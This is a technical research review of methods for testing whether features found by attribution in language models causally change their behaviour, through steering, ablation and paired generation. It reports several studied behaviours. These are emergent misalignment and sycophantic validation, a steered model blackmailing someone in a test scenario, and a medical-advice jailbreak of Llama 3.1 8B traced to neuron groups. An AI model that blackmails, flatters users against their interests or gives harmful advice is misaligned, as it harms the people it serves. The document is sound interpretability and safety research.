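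Attribution scores for one answer may not hold for other answers to the same prompt. Cho, Roh and Kim sampled 500 answers from Qwen3 8B to a question about who sang a song, and grouped them by meaning and attribution scores. The broadest grouping separated answers by style, such as plain sentences about a solo artist and band names followed by a list of members, but the artists named within each group varied widely. A prompt feature with a high score might therefore have influenced how the model phrased its answer more than which artist it named.

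### Passing influence along a graph of words

If the prompt influenced "Sure", and "Sure" influenced the next sentence, the prompt should get some credit for that sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to assign this credit. It works with any method that scores how much earlier words influenced a later one:

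1. For each generated token $t$, score the influence $T_{tj}$ of every earlier token $j$.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the shares for each token add up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along every path through the generated text, and add up the paths.

If $A$ is the matrix of shares, these steps give

$$A_{tj} = \frac{\max(T_{tj}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{tk}, 0)}, \qquad Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

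The power of $A$ is the number of steps in a path. The series ends because influence only moves forwards through the text.

Suppose "Sure" gets 0.7 of its influence from the word "help" in the prompt and 0.3 from the rest of the prompt. A later word, "step", gets 0.1 from "help", 0.1 from the rest of the prompt and 0.8 from "Sure". In total, "help" then accounts for 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 of the influence on "step". If only direct influence were counted, "help" would look no more important than the rest of the prompt.

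Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on whole sentences, using four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five ways of computing the original scores. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether each relevant sentence received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This measure probably favours CAGE somewhat, because adding up indirect paths tends to spread credit more evenly.

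Another test deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16% across the three sets of results. This is better evidence that CAGE identifies sentences the output depended on.

Walker and Ewetz start their graph from words. To start it from a feature, a researcher would add the feature as another source, with its own score for each generated word. The scores for the token where the feature is active already include the feature's influence, so the researcher would need to subtract it. The feature and word scores would also need to use the same units, such as changes in log-probability.

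If $b_t$ is the feature's direct share in word $t$, its total share is

$$f_t = b_t + \sum_{j<t} A_{tj}\, f_j$$

where $j$ runs over the earlier generated words. If the feature has a direct share of 0.5 in "Sure" and none in "step", it gets a total share of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in "step". The graph therefore finds an influence that a fixed-text score for "step" misses.

Setting negative scores to zero is a bigger problem for features, because it hides any feature that works by suppressing words. But keeping negative scores throughout made the results worse. In a deletion test on Qwen 3 8B, where lower is better, CAGE scored 0.186 in its normal form and 0.214 with raw scores, while direct scores got 0.246. Negative values flipped sign along the paths, and some totals grew very large. One compromise is to keep the sign of the feature's own scores and set negative scores to zero only between words.

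Even then, 0.4 is a share of the credit and not a change in probability. The graph contains only the words the model wrote, so it can't show that most replies would have been refusals without the feature. The shares for each word also add up to 1, even if the model would have written that word whatever came before.

### Features that act ahead of time

Some features represent a word that the model will write much later. Anthropic's 2025 case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku include a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote that line.

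The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead. This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did so at the line break. In 25 other poems, they activated features for a chosen word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, possibly because the dictionary had no feature for some of the words.

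The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted "like", and suppressing them led the model to write a transition that suited "habit". A fixed-text score for "rabbit" would understate the features' influence, because the words "like a starving" already make an animal likely and the features helped produce those words.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. The paper counts a model as planning only if it does both. Predicting a later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, since the model may not use that information.

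The simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the word that follows the article. Qwen3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a".

The researchers looked for features tied to the planned word and set them to zero where the model had chosen the right article. This made the right article less likely when it was "an", but had little effect when it was "a", which models tend to write by default. Where models had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random active features didn't help.

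An "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence therefore passes through later features that promote "a" or "an". A frozen score that holds the later MLP outputs fixed would miss this part of the influence.

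There was less evidence of planning in couplets. The researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of 985 first lines. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a sizable effect, since even the best model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

The rest of the second line also changed, but with the rhyme features still changed, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. The attribution graphs suggest this is because attention heads near the end of the second line attend to the end of the first and copy the rhyme from there. The influence mostly skips the words in between, so a fixed-text score could capture it well if the score includes changes in attention.

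Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In all three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on it. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. A feature at the line break could therefore represent the rhyme accurately without influencing which rhyming word the model generates.

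Planning may also occur over longer distances. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated that answer. However, this behavioural evidence doesn't identify the features responsible.

### Generating new text with and without the feature

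To measure both routes together, a researcher has to let the model write new text:

1. Choose the prompts, the feature, its baseline and the outcome to count, such as compliance.
2. Generate many replies with the unmodified model and save the random numbers used to pick each token.
3. Generate the same number of replies with the feature removed, using the same random numbers.
4. Find the first token at which each pair of replies differs.
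5. Count the outcome in both sets and compare the frequencies.

The researcher also has to decide where to remove the feature. If it is removed only in the prompt, it can become active again in the generated text, and the measured effect includes that later activity. Removing it at every position measures what the feature contributes to generation as a whole.

Using the same random numbers keeps chance differences between the runs small. The Gumbel-max trick is a convenient way to do this. For each possible token $v$, the sampler draws a random number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise $g_v$, and picks the token with the highest total:

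$$y_t = \arg\max_v\, (\ell_v + g_v), \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln r_v)$$

This picks tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose "Sure" and its only alternative both have a logit of 0, with noise of 0.9 and 0.3. "Sure" is picked because its total is higher by 0.6. Removing the feature lowers the logit of "Sure" by 1, which brings its total to −0.1, so the alternative is picked instead. If "Sure" had been ahead by more than 1, both runs would have opened with it. Over many pairs of runs, the openings differ 23% of the time, which equals the drop in the probability of "Sure". If the two runs used separate random numbers, the openings would differ 50% of the time.

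Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared randomness to compare different models. Each model's own output probabilities stay the same, so the average difference in scores does too. But its variance falls whenever the two scores are positively correlated:

$$\text{Var}(R - R')_{\text{shared}} = \text{Var}(R - R')_{\text{separate}} - 2\,\text{Cov}(R, R')_{\text{shared}}$$

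On standard benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already uses the Gumbel-max trick, so setting the same random seed for both runs can be enough. Removing one feature is usually a smaller change than switching to another model, so the reduction in samples could be larger here.

Shared randomness can change the result if a judge compares the two replies in each pair directly. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that models' win rates differed between shared and separate randomness, and proved that this can happen even with unlimited samples. Scoring each reply separately avoids the problem.

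A researcher may also want to know what a modified model would have written in place of a text whose random numbers nobody saved. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw noise values that would have produced the original text. At each position, the method draws a total (logit plus noise) for the token that was chosen, then lower totals for all other tokens, and subtracts the original logits to get the noise. Running the modified model with this noise gives one version of what it would have written.

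Many noise values fit the same text, so it makes sense to repeat this several times. The answer also depends on the sampler, because two samplers can assign the same probabilities to tokens and still respond differently to the same change in logits. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise for a different purpose, to control how closely a new text resembles the original.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested edits to whole models, including one meant to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In one example, the museum's founder in the generated text changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, its location from Paris to Rome, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Small changes in wording accumulated quickly, so the later parts of two texts can differ in ways that have little to do with the edit.

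The first difference is easier to interpret because both runs have the same words up to that point, so the feature must have caused the change through the model's internal activity. If most of the pairs that differ in compliance first differ at "Sure", the opening is the likely cause. To test this, the researcher can cut both texts in each pair just after the first different token and have the unmodified model continue each one many times. If compliance still differs, the feature affected compliance at least partly through that token.

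A single fixed-text run is enough to find the first difference. The researcher runs the modified model on the saved reply, adds the saved noise to the new logits at each position, and looks for the first position where a different token would have been chosen. If there is no such position, the modified model would have written the same reply, so the researcher doesn't need to generate it again. In the "Sure" example, this would apply to about 77% of replies.

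*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing a model's sampling settings to reduce noise, because this also changes the model's behaviour. Always picking the most likely token, for example, avoids randomness but can hide a feature's influence. If "Sure" has a probability of 90%, removing the feature lowers it to 77%, and compliance falls by 12 points. "Sure" is still the most likely opening, so this method would show no change.

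### How many samples to generate

For a single prompt, the number of pairs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference within a pair. If the outcome is either yes or no and differs in a share $d$ of pairs, then $V = d - \delta^2$. For a change of five percentage points, this gives:

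| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 50% | 1,560 |

The last row is what to expect from separate random numbers if compliance fell from 50% to 45%. The first row is the best case, where every difference is in the same direction. A trial run of about 100 pairs gives a rough idea of which row applies.

These numbers cover only one prompt. A feature's effect can vary between prompts, and more replies to the same prompt don't reduce that variation. The general formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the number of prompts needed with $K$ replies per prompt in each condition:

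$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between replies to the same prompt, with and without the feature respectively. The formula assumes that the two conditions use separate random numbers, so sharing them should give a more precise estimate.

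Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, and both reply variances are 1/6. Detecting an average change of five points then takes about 1,120 prompts with one reply each, or 176 prompts with ten replies each. Even with unlimited replies per prompt, it would take 71 prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining paired comparisons with averages over many replies can reveal differences several times smaller.

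Replies to the same prompt, or to rewordings of it, aren't independent evidence about other prompts. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their rewordings. It also compares two sets of samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The same check works here with two sets of replies from the unmodified model, generated with different random numbers. If such sets often appear to differ significantly, the error estimates are too small.

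## Testing whether high-scoring features change behaviour

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to test each one by generating hundreds of replies with and without it. Researchers therefore use attribution scores to choose a short list, then raise or lower each feature on it and count how often the behaviour appears.

### OpenAI's search for features behind bad replies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran this kind of test on two behaviours. The first was emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on inaccurate health information also behaved badly on unrelated topics. The second was what they call undesirable validation, in which a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They picked prompts to which the same model sometimes replied well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of replies for the first behaviour and 148 for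 the second.

Let $a_t$ be the model's activity in a middle layer at prompt token $t$, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, and $g_t(C)$ the gradient of the log-loss of a completion $C$. A feature's score at that token is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the feature's projection returned to its average:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -\left(g_t(C) \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

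They average this over the prompt's tokens, subtract the same average for the good completion $C'$, and average the result over all pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so $a_t$ is identical for the two. The difference at each token is therefore

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\left(\left(g_t(C) - g_t(C')\right) \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Suppose a feature's projection is 5 above its average, and its gradient is −0.02 for the bad reply and 0.01 for the good one. Its scores are 0.10 and −0.05 respectively, a difference of 0.15. By this estimate, the feature's activity at that token raised the odds of the bad reply relative to the good one by about 16%. A feature that activates only during the reply gets no score, because the average covers only the prompt.

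Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest score differences from a dictionary of about two million. Many of the top features for misalignment had decoder vectors close to the output vectors of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They then steered with each feature separately, lowering it in the misaligned model to see if bad replies became rarer and raising it in a separate, well-behaved model to see if bad replies became more common. GPT-5 graded the replies.

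For comparison, they chose another 100 features by how much their activation differed between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), started the same way. It ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest of these, a "toxic persona" feature, had ranked tenth by activation increase.

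For both behaviours, attribution found more features that could increase or decrease the behaviour than activation differences did, and their average effect was larger. Activation differences can miss important features because extra training also changes features unrelated to the behaviour. Attribution also needs only one model, so an auditor can use it without a well-behaved version to compare against.

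The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using gradients, because the two lists differ in their data as well as their formula. The attribution list came from good and bad replies by one model, while the activation list came from differences between two models.

### One feature at the top of both lists

The same feature had the highest attribution difference for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It was also the strongest of all the features tested at producing these behaviours. Raising it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% figure is presumably in percentage points, because the model had no misaligned behaviour before steering.

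The texts that activate this feature most are long political arguments about policy and ideology. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". Steering with it produced replies that GPT-5 described as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, which is why it is called the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating texts would have made it look like a politics feature.

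Raising the feature may have produced bad replies in both tests because the two behaviours share a cause. Alternatively, raising it may make any reply extreme, and the grader may mark extreme replies as bad in both tests. Comparing the steered replies with the original bad ones would help to distinguish these explanations. If the original replies gave harmful advice in a calm tone while the steered ones were full of rage, the feature would be producing a different kind of bad reply.

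### What steering leaves open

Raising a feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, but not that it produced the behaviour in the original text. For example, a feature for film villains might be off throughout a prompt and still make the model write like a villain when a researcher forces it on. In a real case, raising a "desperation" feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone in a scenario where it normally refused.

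Lowering a feature in the misaligned model tests the original question more directly, but it can go too far. Steering usually adds or subtracts the same vector at every token. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the researcher subtracts 10, the model's state moves to −8 along that feature's direction, a value the feature could not produce if its activation is never negative. Subtracting that much may remove the behaviour even if setting the feature to zero would have changed nothing. The attribution score estimates the effect of returning the feature to its average, so a strong result from steering doesn't directly confirm the score.

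Raising a feature and lowering it can also have very different effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion post from December 2025, examines features whose activation fell after training on bad advice. Raising one of these, an "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of replies incoherent. But lowering many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona features drive it.

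Redundancy could produce the same pattern. If several features each keep the model helpful, removing one leaves the others in place, while strongly raising any one of them could be enough to restore good behaviour. One of the ten features that best restored good behaviour responds to grief-filled notices and promotes words such as "sadly" and "tragic". It may work by giving the model a sombre tone that makes malice unlikely. If so, its effect would do little to explain why the model had become malicious.

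### A jailbreak traced to groups of neurons

The ADAG study by Arora and colleagues tested attribution on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The prompt sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. Earlier researchers had written more than 150 variants of it, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% across these variants.

Arora and colleagues traced every variant from the last token before the reply, scoring each neuron's contribution to the five most likely first tokens. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups and calculated how each group's attribution correlated with the share of harmful replies across the variants. Then, on the original prompt, they either zeroed or doubled a group's activations at every token position. They generated 50 replies for each setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was harmful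 and whether it was coherent.

With no change to the model, 28% of replies were harmful and 5% were incoherent. The table shows the five groups they reported:

| Group and label | Correlation with harmful replies | Harmful: off | Harmful: doubled | Incoherent: off | Incoherent: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3, "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| C9, "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
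| C16, "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| C8, "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| C1, "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

C3 and C9 behave as their correlations suggest. Switching off C3, which had more influence in the safer variants, made harmful replies far more common, and so did doubling C9, which had more influence in the riskier variants. Even if every incoherent reply counted as harmful, at least 67% of replies with C3 off and 77% with C9 doubled were both harmful and coherent, so incoherent text can't explain these results.

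Doubling group C9 raised the share of harmful replies by 62 percentage points, about eight times the standard error. Switching it off, which measures its contribution to the original behaviour, lowered the share by only 16 points, about twice the standard error. The evidence that C9 can cause harmful replies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was a main cause of them on this prompt.

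For C16, C8 and C1, the correlations and the interventions disagree. With C16 and C8 switched off, none of the 50 replies was harmful, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both features had more influence in the safer variants, which suggested that switching them off would increase harmful replies. C1 had slightly more influence in the riskier variants, but switching it off doubled the harmful share. Doubling either C1 or C8 also raised the share, but only by 10 points, about one standard error.

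A correlation across prompts can have the wrong sign because changing the wording changes several groups at once. Suppose C8 pushes towards harmful replies and C3 pushes three times as hard against them, so that the model's overall tendency is

$$H = \text{C8} - 3 \times \text{C3}$$

If C3 and C8 both have a strength of 1 on one prompt, then $H = -2$. If a new wording raises both to 2, then $H = -4$. Harm falls as C8 rises, which gives a negative correlation, but that correlation mostly reflects C3. Switching off C8 alone on the first prompt lowers $H$ from −2 to −3, which correctly shows that C8 was adding to the harm.

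Arora and colleagues suggest that the C16 group handles instruction-following in general. A model that stops following the request gives no harmful advice, but it may give no useful advice either. Counting the replies that were both safe and helpful would show whether switching the group off made the model safer or just less responsive.

Some of the five first tokens may open a safe reply and others a harmful one, so a group that raises all five gets a high attribution score without favouring either kind of reply. This could explain C1, whose correlation was weak anyway. A score based on the difference between a typical harmful opening and a typical safe one would fit the behaviour better.

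### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Researchers who only want to steer a model don't need to know what a feature did in a particular text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed a quick test of what a feature can do. They take the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's VocabProj list, raise the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

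$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{raised}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

A token's rank hardly affects the output score when the token is near the top, so the score is close to the probability that the feature assigns to its best token.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and at high strength it just repeated "hair". Another feature activates on "primary" and has the same word at the top of its VocabProj list, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at lower strengths, and at very high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary".

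Arad and colleagues tested 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They counted how many of a feature's top 20 tokens appeared in short texts generated while steering that feature. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. The gain also held within the later layers, where output features are common. But the score and the test use the same 20 tokens, so some agreement was likely.

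A more independent test used AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model grades replies for fluency, following the instructions and including the chosen concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The paper's main claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing its results with the lower scores that AxBench had published for SAEs. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

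Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, selected features without needing a list of expected tokens. They measured how much raising each feature changes the average log-probability of the model's top predictions, and kept the features with the largest changes. Across three models, this gave steering scores 52.5% higher on average than selecting by output score. They also trained 90 SAEs and found that those with easier-to-label features were only slightly better for steering (rank correlation 0.30). The correlation disappeared once they kept only the features with large effects, so a clear label is poor evidence that a feature controls behaviour.

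### Whether attribution predicts the result of steering

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their gradient estimates identified the strongest feature for steering in 16 of 28 sets of candidates. The largest coefficient in a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the output from a feature's activity, identified it in only one set, and a statistical test of feature importance identified it in three.

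They also chose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and removed them on another. The features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. This is good evidence that attribution finds features that affect the output on new prompts. But they measured the change in the log-probability of a short answer, which is much simpler than a behaviour such as giving harmful advice.

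Probes did particularly badly at predicting the direction of an effect, getting it right for only 17% to 35% of removals. This is partly because these probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect for features active only at earlier tokens. The researchers counted each of those predictions as wrong.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much weaker results on GPT-2 small. They trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise positive film reviews, and used three attribution methods to score each feature's influence on the classifier's output. The methods agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They then steered the language model with the features and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28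 with the size of the change and almost no correlation with its direction.

The low correlations are only weak evidence against attribution, because the scores were for the classifier's output, while the steering test measured the language model's output. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making the language model more likely to write "wonderful". The study also shows that agreement between attribution methods can't replace an intervention, since the methods can all explain the wrong output.

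Another problem was that averaging scores over texts reversed their correlation with the direction of the effect of removing features. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features that were active in a particular sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for scores from that sentence and −0.31 for scores averaged over many sentences. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over prompts to reduce noise, so their scores may be misleading for any one reply.

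Selecting features by attribution doesn't always work much better than selecting them by activation difference. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) scored 83.96 when it chose units by their estimated effect on the output and 83.12 when it chose them by activation difference. Random choice scored clearly lower, at 79.08.

The order of features within a list may also mean little. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features by activation statistics and took the top 100. They then replaced the lower half with features drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the original 100. In 32 attempts, a few sets would be expected to do better by luck, but the result is a reason to test more than the first few features on a list.

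### Controls for a claim about behaviour

Steering a feature, like removing one, should be compared with changing other features by a similar amount. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of an image model, measured how much steering with one set of features changed a later target feature. Features with high attribution changed the target by 7.70 on average, more than 30 times the 0.23 for random active features. But the features with high attribution were also more active, so the researchers made larger changes to them. Per unit of change, their effect was still about 10 times as large.

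Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead adjusted each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{neutral text}}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

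A vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from telling users what they want to hear changed the measured preference by 4.23. Of 320 random vectors, 95% had effects below 2.35. For vectors drawn only from the eight directions in which the model's activity varies most, the same cutoff was 3.84. Random vectors without this restriction are therefore an easy comparison to beat in steering too.

The steered text also has to remain coherent, because a model may stop showing a behaviour simply because it is writing nonsense. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text, so it calibrated the strength for each feature. Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. Reporting the behaviour at several strengths is better still, since it shows whether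 the effect appears before the text becomes incoherent.

Even coherent steering can have side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the logits across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. Statistics collected before any steering partly predicted both. Using these statistics to choose features improved consistency and reduced side effects in GPT-2 small, but mainly improved consistency in Pythia 70M and mainly reduced side effects in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature that does well in one model or on one measure still needs testing on the others.

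Researchers should select features on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, the best of 100 features may look good partly by chance. The new prompts should also rule out simpler explanations. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a feature that seems to make a model more likely to choose honest answers might just make it more likely to choose the letter B. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks for this by separately changing the letters, the order of the answers and the meaning attached to each letter. Luo and colleagues found that a larger preference for the right answer need not lead to more right answers. On new data, the change in preference carried over in only one of their two models, and the change in accuracy carried over in neither.

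The grader needs to be checked too. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters and found agreement of only 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they didn't use the judge to settle their main question. Wang and colleagues read a sample of high-scoring replies from every model they called misaligned, to confirm that most of those replies really were misaligned.

Evidence that a feature causes a behaviour is stronger if steering the feature can both induce the behaviour and remove it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) kept features that could induce misalignment in a normal model and repair it in a misaligned one, while keeping incoherence below a limit. They chose the features on 44 prompts and used separate prompts for final evaluation. They then repeated the training on bad advice with a penalty that stopped these features from moving in the harmful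 direction. Averaged over six kinds of advice, this reduced misalignment on unrelated topics by 93%, while the share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice almost as often as they did without the penalty.

Preventing the features from changing during training gives stronger evidence than steering alone, because misalignment then mostly fails to develop. But when training went on for much longer, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers. The features therefore mattered for how the behaviour normally develops, but the model could develop it without them.

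To show that a feature contributed to the original replies, a researcher has to use the model and prompts that produced them, and generate pairs of new replies with and without the feature set to its baseline where it was active, using the same random numbers within each pair. Suppose raising a feature in a well-behaved model increases the rate of bad replies by 50 percentage points, but removing it from the misaligned model lowers the rate only from 40% to 37%. The feature can cause the behaviour but contributed little to it here, unless another feature compensated for its removal. Detecting a drop that small would take about 860 pairs of replies to one prompt if the outcomes differed in a tenth of the pairs.

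Repeating the test on many prompts can also check the attribution scores. If the scores measure the feature's influence, removing the feature should reduce bad replies most on the prompts where it scored highest. If the reduction is the same on every prompt, the scores may still be useful for finding a feature to steer with, but they don't indicate which replies the feature influenced.
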